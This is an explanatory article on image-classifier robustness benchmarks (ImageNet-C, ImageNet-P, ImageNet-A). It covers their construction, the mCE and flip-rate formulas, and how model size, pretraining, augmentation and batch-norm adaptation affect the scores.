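# What image benchmarks of corruptions, renditions and naturally adversarial examples showed about model size, pretraining and data augmentation

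## What the tests measure and who built them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "strawberry" or "Persian cat". Most classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the function returns the right names for a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers then test the classifier by counting its right answers on pictures that were not in that collection.

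For years, researchers tested image classifiers on pictures from the same source as the training pictures, and by that measure the networks improved until they appeared to beat people. From 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere tested them on other kinds of pictures. ImageNet-C holds photographs with noise, blur, fog and similar damage. ImageNet-A holds ordinary photographs that a network had misclassified. ImageNet-R holds renditions, which are depictions of objects other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, toys and sculptures. These benchmarks test robustness, which Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, defined as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". Researchers wanted to know whether larger networks, more data or altered training pictures make a classifier more robust, or only more accurate in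 general.

### ImageNet and the yardstick networks

All three tests are based on ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 classes, and in work on robustness "ImageNet" nearly always means this subset. Since 2012 it has contained 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most researchers report results on the validation images and loosely call them the test set.

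To fill each class, the organisers searched Flickr and other search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that the object was in the picture. The labels are good: when the organisers rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) points out that the instructions asked for photographs only and ruled out paintings and drawings. The photographs also tend to be clear close-ups of a single thing.

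The usual score is top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's most confident label is wrong. Top-1 accuracy is 100% minus this error. All mistakes count equally, so confusing two of the list's 120 dog breeds adds as much to the error as taking a dog for a container ship. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the true label is not among the network's five most confident. The organisers chose this measure because a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error at about 5%. Some writers called the networks superhuman, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues replied in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) that performance is "decidedly subhuman" once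 the test images no longer resemble the training images.

Four networks are used repeatedly for comparison. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described one of them, AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, and has 60 million parameters. AlexNet won the 2012 competition by a wide margin and turned the field towards neural networks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured its top-1 error at 43.5% and used the network as the baseline for ImageNet-C.

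ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks with 50 and 152 layers, from a team at Microsoft Research. Before them, extra layers could do harm. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained a plain network of 34 layers and got a higher error (28.5%) than with 18 layers (27.9%). Their remedy was a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers to its output. The block then computes $y = F(x) + x$, and training has only to find the correction $F$. With shortcuts, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%. ResNet-50 reached 22.9% and ResNet-152 reached 21.4%, for about three times the computation. The two share a design and differ in depth, which makes them a convenient pair for testing the effect of size. (Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 an error of 23.9%. He and colleagues averaged the network's answers over ten crops of each image, and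 this lowers the figure a little.)

The vision transformer largely replaces convolutions with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches and fed them to the transformer in sequence, as if they were words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. After training on ImageNet alone, the vision transformer scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. After training first on 303 million images from a Google collection, its largest version reached a top-1 accuracy of 88.55%. Differences between it and a ResNet may therefore reflect the training data as well as the design.

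### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and its test data. For example, cows mostly appear in photographs of green pasture, so a network may learn to identify them by the grass. Test photographs from the same source will not reveal this because they also contain grass, but a photograph of a cow on a beach might. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on test data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on test data that differs from it.

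Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divided shifts by their origin. A synthetic shift is made by altering existing images with a program, such as one that adds fog to a holiday photograph. When the images differ without having been altered, the shift is natural. Health workers in Thailand encountered a natural shift when software for detecting diabetic eye disease performed worse in the field than in the laboratory. ImageNet-C is synthetic, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are natural. A painting of a lighthouse looks very different from a photograph of one, but nobody altered the image file to test a network.

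Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control precisely. A program can apply the same blur to 50,000 images at a chosen strength, and the images don't need to be relabeled. It is harder to simulate how real scenes vary in composition, lighting and objects, because nobody has a formula for that variation.

Natural shifts can occur even when researchers try to avoid them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images, using Flickr photographs from a similar period and giving workers the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of networks. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance would account for only about one point with that many images. The newest networks lost slightly less than the old ones, which is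 evidence against blaming the drop on a decade of tuning to the original test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder, and keeping only the easiest candidates restored the original scores almost exactly. The size of the effect is disputed. Hendrycks, Basart and their co-authors cite a later analysis that found statistical bias in the construction of the new set and put the corrected drop at 3.6%.

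### Average case and worst case

When Hendrycks and Dietterich began, "robustness" in computer vision mainly meant resistance to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, computed to change the network's answer while a person still sees the same object. They noted that speech recognition researchers worried more about street noise and background chatter than about adversarial audio, because such noise is everywhere. They proposed the same emphasis for images and gave formulas for both kinds of robustness, to adversarial examples and to everyday noise.

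Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its true label and $\mathcal{D}$ the source from which the images and labels come. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that $f(x)=y$. A corruption $c$ is a non-adversarial degradation of the image, such as noise, blur, fog or the artefacts of JPEG compression, and $C$ is the set of corruptions a classifier might meet. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

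The inner part is the accuracy on images that have all undergone one corruption. The outer part, $\mathbb{E}$, averages those accuracies over the corruptions, weighting each by how often it occurs. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of small numbers added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is the largest size the attacker is allowed. Under the most common measure, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than $b$. Basart gives 8 on a scale of 255 as the standard limit. The score is the model's accuracy under the most damaging pattern within the limit. The formula as written uses one pattern for all images, but in practice attackers compute a new one for each image, which is a harsher test.

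Suppose that fog and noise are the only corruptions and occur equally often, and that a classifier names 80% of foggy images and 60% of noisy ones correctly. Its corruption robustness is 70%, but its adversarial robustness could still be close to zero, since a single well-chosen $\delta$ can make it that low. Conversely, a guarantee against every tiny $\delta$ does not cover thick fog, which changes the pixels by far more than $b$. Corruptions also do not depend on the classifier, so one fixed set of damaged images can be used to test every network, whereas an attacker tailors $\delta$ to the network under attack.

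Unlike the minimum, the average has the weakness of depending on $C$ and on how often each corruption really happens. ImageNet-C's designers settled both by choosing fifteen corruptions they judged common. A good score is evidence about those fifteen, and the Berkeley researchers later disagreed about whether it is evidence about anything wider.

### Three proposed remedies

The simplest proposal was a larger model, with more layers or more parameters: ResNet-152 in place of ResNet-50, say.

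Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before training it for the task of interest or applying it to that task. The full ImageNet collection has about ten times as many labelled images as the 1,000-class subset. One network in the 2020 experiments was pretrained to predict the hashtags on roughly a billion Instagram pictures, about a thousand times as many images as the subset contains. Researchers hope that a broader collection will already include many of the kinds of image that a narrower one lacks.

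Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Ordinary training already crops and mirrors them. Stronger versions chain together random edits, or repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork so that the network relies less on surface texture. If a network trains on the fog and noise that ImageNet-C contains, its score no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to do this, and to disclose it if they did.

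Larger models, pretraining and data augmentation can each raise accuracy on ordinary images too, and a network that is better at recognising objects in general will usually do better on damaged or unusual pictures. A higher score on ImageNet-C therefore does not by itself prove that a network is more robust.

### The researchers and their reasons

Dan Hendrycks helped build all three tests. Hendrycks earned a doctorate at Berkeley under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt and later became director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks made ImageNet-C with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, and ImageNet-A with Song, Steinhardt, Steven Basart of the University of Chicago and Kevin Zhao of the University of Washington. Hendrycks worked on ImageNet-R as part of a larger team from Berkeley, Chicago and Google.

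Rohan Taori, Vaishaal Shankar, Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt were at Berkeley too. With Achal Dave of Carnegie Mellon University and Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, they tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-A. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, and that only training on more diverse data helped on several natural shifts. The ImageNet-R team replied within the year that augmentation did help on renditions and on real blurry photographs. In 2021 Carlini wrote a research agenda for AI safety with Hendrycks and Steinhardt, both from the ImageNet-R team, and John Schulman of OpenAI.

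In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues gave the fullest statement of why safety researchers cared about robustness. They listed it as one of four problem areas, beside monitoring, alignment and the wider systems around a model. They worried about the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but that a system will inevitably meet some of the time. To avoid potentially fatal errors, a self-driving car must recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on a panel of lights, and must ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They also cited the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to market anomalies and set off a feedback loop that erased about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. They argued that existing massive datasets would not be enough, because cars trained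 on petabytes of driving data still failed on unusual roads.

In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for AI safety researchers, Hendrycks said the agenda had kept existential risk implicit so as not to put off academic readers. Robustness bears on that risk, on this account, because a powerful system pursuing a goal might meet an extreme or novel event and begin to pursue the wrong thing. Image benchmarks don't measure this, so the link between misclassified images and misdirected agents rests on argument. Hendrycks granted that existential catastrophes would probably require capable agents, but held that researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the toy worlds and physics simulators common in research on such agents. Even for handwritten digits, Hendrycks said, nobody had a classifier that was highly reliable on atypical inputs.

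The stated motive also fits some of the tests better than others. ImageNet-C measures average performance under common image corruptions, while the agenda is about rare and extreme events and calls for benchmarks on which accuracy falls steeply. ImageNet-A, which contains photographs of odd scenes that networks misclassify, is closer to the example of the stop sign on a shirt.

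## 2018–2019: ImageNet-C and the first measurements of corruption robustness

Before ImageNet-C, researchers who tested networks on corrupted images each chose their own corruptions. Among the cases Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, Hosseini and colleagues used impulse noise to make Google's image-recognition service fail, and Dodge and Karam compared people with networks on blur and Gaussian noise. Such results are hard to compare, and a researcher can always pick the corruption on which a new method happens to do well. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted everyone to test on the same fixed set of corruptions.

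### Construction

ImageNet-C uses programs to generate fifteen corruptions in four families. The noise family contains Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, shot noise, which is caused by light arriving in discrete particles, and impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly coloured pixels like those that bit errors cause. The four blurs imitate an out-of-focus lens, a frosted window, a moving camera and a camera approaching the object quickly. The weather family contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital family contains contrast changes, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

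Each corruption comes in five severities, from barely visible to almost completely destroying the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 combinations of corruption and severity to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million test pictures. Where they could, they also varied the corruption from picture to picture, so that each foggy photograph has its own fog pattern.

The rule against training on the fifteen corruptions is based on earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to cope with other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation).

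Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) published a first version as a preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. It reported the same ImageNet-C results as the 2019 version but banned training on the corruptions, which the 2019 version only discouraged. Its second dataset was Icons-50, which contained 10,000 icons from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. A ResNet trained on every style except Microsoft's correctly classified only 58.3% of Microsoft's icons, compared with 97.2% of unseen versions of icons in familiar styles. The 2019 version replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which tests whether a network's answers are stable.

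### The formulas

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides the object, while a change in brightness seldom does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

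Because better general accuracy also lowers the mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second score, which first subtracts the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

The relative mCE is an average over the fifteen corruptions. It compares how much accuracy two networks lose to the corruptions, regardless of their accuracy on clean images.

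Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet, but its accuracy drops slightly more from its clean level. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 80, meaning 80% of AlexNet's error, so it gets $0.80\times 88.6=70.9\%$ of the noisy images wrong, 17.7 points less than AlexNet. Noise raises ResNet-50's error by $70.9-23.9=47.0$ points from a clean error of 23.9%, and AlexNet's by $88.6-43.5=45.1$ points from 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore $100\times 47.0/45.1$, or 104.

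| Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50, corruption error | ResNet-50, relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
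| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

### From AlexNet to ResNet

Across the whole benchmark, mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. VGG-19, a plain convolutional network that came between them, had an mCE of 88.9 and a relative mCE of 122.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

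Although the average losses were similar, ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy than AlexNet to brightness changes and fog, and much more to elastic stretching and JPEG compression. The conclusion that robustness stood still also depends on measuring the loss by subtraction, in percentage points. Without the division by AlexNet's errors, the average error on corrupted images is about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50, so the two lost about 35 and 37 points. But AlexNet started with only 56.5% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, instead divide accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure AlexNet kept 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%, which is a clear improvement. Neither measure is plainly the right one.

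### What lowered the error

Hendrycks and Dietterich then looked for networks and methods that did better on corrupted images than their clean accuracy would suggest. They found the largest gains in two newer designs, DenseNet, which feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier layers, and ResNeXt, which splits each block into parallel branches. DenseNet-121, for example, does worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones.

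| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The larger versions of DenseNet and ResNeXt were more accurate than the smaller ones and also more robust as measured by relative mCE, which was about eight points lower. The effect of size was less consistent among ResNets. Going from 18 layers to 50 left the relative mCE about the same. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, later reported an mCE of 69.0 for ResNet-101 and 69.3 for ResNet-152, so doubling the depth from 50 layers helped but adding another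 51 did not. Two small networks designed for mobile devices did slightly worse than larger ones of similar accuracy, which counts against the idea that simpler models generalise better.

Multiscale networks gave a more modest improvement. An ordinary convolutional network builds up a view of the whole image layer by layer, whereas a multiscale network processes coarse and fine versions of it together at each layer. Two such designs reached mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6, both with a clean error of 24.6%, which is slightly worse than ResNet-50's clean error. One of the two, the Multigrid network, was noticeably better on noise, perhaps because the coarse view reduces the effect of stray pixels.

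Two of the methods kept ResNet-50 but changed the images. The first, histogram equalisation, evens out the contrast within each region of an image. Five more rounds of training on equalised images lowered the network's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. The second method, training on both ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in other artistic styles, lowered it from 76.7 to 69.3.

Some plausible methods failed to improve robustness. Removing noise from images before classification raised the mCE to 82.1, apparently because it also removed fine detail from images without noise. Averaging the network's predictions over ten crops of each image improved accuracy, but by no more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Stability training, which trains a network to give the same answer for a noisy copy of an image as for the original, made the mCE worse at every setting tested.

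### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P tests whether a network keeps its answer while a picture changes slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames, made with one of ten perturbations. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time; in others it tilts, rotates or slowly brightens. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames there are $m(n-1)$ steps from one frame to the next, and the flip probability is the share of them at which the answer changes:

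$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{number of steps at which the answer changes}}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

In noise sequences, each frame is a fresh noisy copy of the original, so it is compared with the clean first frame. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. When the picture changed in scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps and AlexNet at 23.5%, which gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a network that gave the same wrong answer throughout would get a perfect score.

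The larger designs were also more stable, with a mean flip rate of 58.0 for ResNet-50 and 43.2 for ResNeXt-101. But more stable networks were not always more robust to corruption. VGG-19 had a lower flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a higher mCE.

The most surprising gain came from Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial examples that other researchers had already broken. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public ResNet-50 with this defence on a version of ImageNet-P made from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of smaller pictures. Across noise, blur, weather and digital changes, its predictions flipped 41% less often than the undefended network's. A defence that fails against an attacker can therefore still help against ordinary disturbances. The experiment measured stability on small images, so it is not evidence about mCE on ImageNet-C.

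### How much the score depends on its design

AlexNet's errors are fixed constants in the formula and act as weights on the corruptions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them. A point of error on brightness changes moves the mCE 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. In practice, the weighting has little effect on rankings. The nine unadapted networks for which Schneider and colleagues give both scores rank in the same order by mCE as by plain accuracy, apart from one tie.

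The weights are more uneven in the relative mCE, which divides by AlexNet's loss of accuracy on each corruption. AlexNet lost 13.0 points to brightness changes and 48.8 to impulse noise, so a point lost to brightness counts nearly four times as much as one lost to impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a compact network with about AlexNet's accuracy, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression. The AlexNet-to-ResNet finding holds despite these uneven weights, since the unweighted losses of 35 and 37 points give almost the same ratio as the official score.

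Some researchers no longer use AlexNet as the baseline. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) argues that a fixed-depth network is a poor baseline for networks with adaptive depth. The argument is weak, because dividing two networks' errors by the same constant doesn't change how they compare on any one corruption. A more practical problem is that "mCE" no longer always means the same quantity. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline of 100% error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had allowed. It also averages over 19 corruptions, including the four spare ones. Even with the original fifteen corruptions, a 100% baseline would change ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 61. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting both averages.

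The choice of corruptions is a more serious problem. Laugros and colleagues argued that ImageNet-C has too many noises (three) and blurs (four), and no hidden objects, shifts or rotations. They trained a ResNet-18 on images with Gaussian noise and found that it kept 98% of its accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, against 79% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Training on one blur likewise protected the network against the other three. This contradicts the earlier blur result behind the no-training rule, though their task was much easier than ImageNet's, with only five broad classes such as bird and fish. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found the most overlap among the noises, the blurs and pixelation, which make up eight of the fifteen corruptions. A method that handles fine-grained damage can therefore improve on about half the benchmark at once. The improvement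 may not carry over to other kinds of damage. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced ten corruptions designed to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several augmentation methods did worse on them.

Averaging over severities weights the worst and mildest damage equally, although nobody has measured how often either occurs. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth severity because it often hides the object completely. If people can't name the object either, an error at that severity is little evidence about the network. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) tested people and networks over a continuous range of damage and found that covering only part of the range can bias the result. The gap between people and networks was larger than earlier tests had suggested,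 especially for blur, so the gap in those tests was not just a product of their coarse severity scale.

The file format of ImageNet-C affects results more than one would expect. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds a second, faint corruption to each one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared these files with the same corruptions applied in the computer's memory. An Inception v3 network (a convolutional design from Google) trained with Gaussian noise classified 57% of the images correctly at the highest severity of that noise when it was applied in memory. Its accuracy fell to 10% on the published files, though a person can hardly see the difference. Averaged over the five severities, training with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 percentage points in memory and by less than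 4 on the files. Comparisons between papers therefore need to account for which version each used, and Taori and colleagues test the two separately for this reason.

### Letting the network adapt

Schneider and colleagues raised a different objection. ImageNet-C requires a network to classify each picture as if it had never encountered the corruption before. But a hospital scanner with a flaw, or a car's camera in a sandstorm, produces a series of pictures with the same damage. They argued that a network should be allowed to use this repetition, and showed that doing so takes little computation.

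Their method relies on batch normalisation, a component of most convolutional networks of the period. Each layer produces many grids of numbers called feature maps, which record where some pattern occurs in the picture. Batch normalisation rescales every number $z$ in a feature map:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that feature map, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. After training, engineers normally freeze $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ at their values for the training images. An edge detector responds more weakly to blurred images, so the frozen values no longer fit and later layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on.

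The remedy is to estimate the mean and variance again from the corrupted pictures. This requires no labels and no retraining. With only a few pictures the estimate is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix the old value $\mu_s$ with the new value $\mu_t$:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and do the same for the variance. The number of new pictures is $n$, and $N$ sets how much the old value counts. If $N$ is 16, a single new picture has a weight of one seventeenth.

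When ResNet-50 adapted to all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting to eight images lowered mCE to 65.0, and adapting to one lowered it to 71.4. All 25 networks in a standard software library improved, typically by about ten points. Nado, Padhy and colleagues at Google independently had the same idea and reached an mCE of 60.3 in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020). An adapted ResNet-50 therefore did about as well as the much larger ResNeXt-101 had in the original experiments.

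These results undermine using ImageNet-C to predict how a model will perform on a camera with a constant fault. They also show that a substantial part of the error did not come from lost information. Corruption had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points, and adaptation recovered 11.5 of them using features the network already had. ResNet-50s built without batch normalisation scored about 72, better than the unadapted network but much worse than the adapted one, so batch normalisation was not itself the cause.

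Adaptation can also change how methods rank. When neither network adapted, AugMix, an augmentation method that blends randomly edited copies of a picture, had a worse mCE than training on adversarial noise (65.3 against 63.4). With adaptation, AugMix did better (51.0 against 53.6). A comparison of methods therefore holds only for the conditions tested, and Schneider and colleagues reasonably asked researchers to report adapted scores alongside the usual ones.

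The original test still serves its purpose of measuring how a model responds to an unfamiliar corruption without warning. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, the error stayed above 99%. The gain was intermediate on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where the error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%.

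Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, explained the pattern. Re-estimating one mean and one variance per feature map can undo a change that affects every picture, and every part of a picture, in the same way. If all images become greener, a moderate amount of green is no longer evidence for a frog, and shifting the mean corrects for that. Re-estimation lowers accuracy when the change is uneven. When Burns and Steinhardt put black borders around Tiny ImageNet test images, leaving the middle of each picture unchanged, re-estimation cut accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8%. On the re-collected ImageNet test set of Recht et al., it cut accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%.

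Adaptation assumes that the new pictures contain much the same mix of objects as the training set. This assumption can fail for the car in the sandstorm, because on a motorway its camera records mostly other cars. When Burns and Steinhardt adapted a network to corrupted pictures from only one of ten classes, its accuracy fell below 50%, whereas adapting to all ten had raised it from 72.3% to 83.6%. Leaving the last layers unadapted prevented most of the damage, because early layers respond to edges and colours that all classes share.

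Pretraining on a very large image collection removed the benefit of adaptation. Schneider and colleagues compared two ResNeXt-101 networks of the same design. Adaptation lowered the mCE from 66.6 to 56.7 for the network trained only on ImageNet. The other, which they describe as pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, scored 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it. For a larger network with the same pretraining, adaptation raised the mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. They inferred that pretraining on the Instagram images had already made these networks' internal statistics stable under image corruption.

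## 2019: ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a network failed on them

Unlike ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that ordinary ImageNet scores overstated how well networks recognize objects, because a network can classify many test pictures correctly by relying on a shortcut, such as the pasture behind a cow. They therefore collected new photographs and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This method is called adversarial filtering, and they named the remaining photographs natural adversarial examples.

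### How the photographs were selected

Hendrycks and colleagues kept 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals far more about a network's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They dropped classes that overlap (bee and honeycomb), often serve as a backdrop (valley) or have changed a lot since 2012 (iPod).

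The photographs came mainly from iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because the filter would have removed every picture in some classes.

Two ResNet-50 networks filtered the photographs. One had received extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was used without its remaining 800 outputs. Each classified ten crops of every photograph. A photograph was removed if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.

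Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, 8,925 passed this filter. Some mistakes were very common, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 examples of each, which left 1,452 photographs. They picked 80 of these by hand, about one in a thousand of the original downloads, and could have picked hundreds more with more time.

Graduate students spent several months selecting the final 7,500 photographs. They memorised the class list so that they could reject photographs showing objects from two classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the students' accuracy on the test at about 90%, which is roughly what ordinary networks achieve on the usual ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The researchers also built a companion test, ImageNet-O, which measures whether networks can detect objects from unfamiliar classes.

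### Scores by remedy

The baseline is a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch, separately from the two filters. It scored 2.17%, while random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. A 2021 revision of the paper added DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

| Remedy | Network or method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 | 2.17 |
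| Augmentation | Adversarial training | 1.68 |
| Augmentation | Stylised images | 2.30 |
| Augmentation | AugMix | 3.8 |
| Augmentation | Cutout | 4.4 |
| Augmentation | Mixup | 6.6 |
| Augmentation | CutMix | 7.3 |
| More data | Pretraining on Places365 | 1.56 |
| More data | Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.4 |
| Size | ResNet-101 | 4.7 |
| Size | ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| Design | Res2Net-50 | 14.6 |
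| Design and size | Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| Design | DeiT-small | 19.1 |
| Design and size | DeiT-base | 28.2 |

Augmentation added about five points at best. The most successful methods, Mixup and CutMix, combine two training pictures. Mixup averages their pixels and labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one onto the other. Training on stylised images had clearly helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, made the score slightly worse. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a method can help with synthetic damage but not with some natural shifts.

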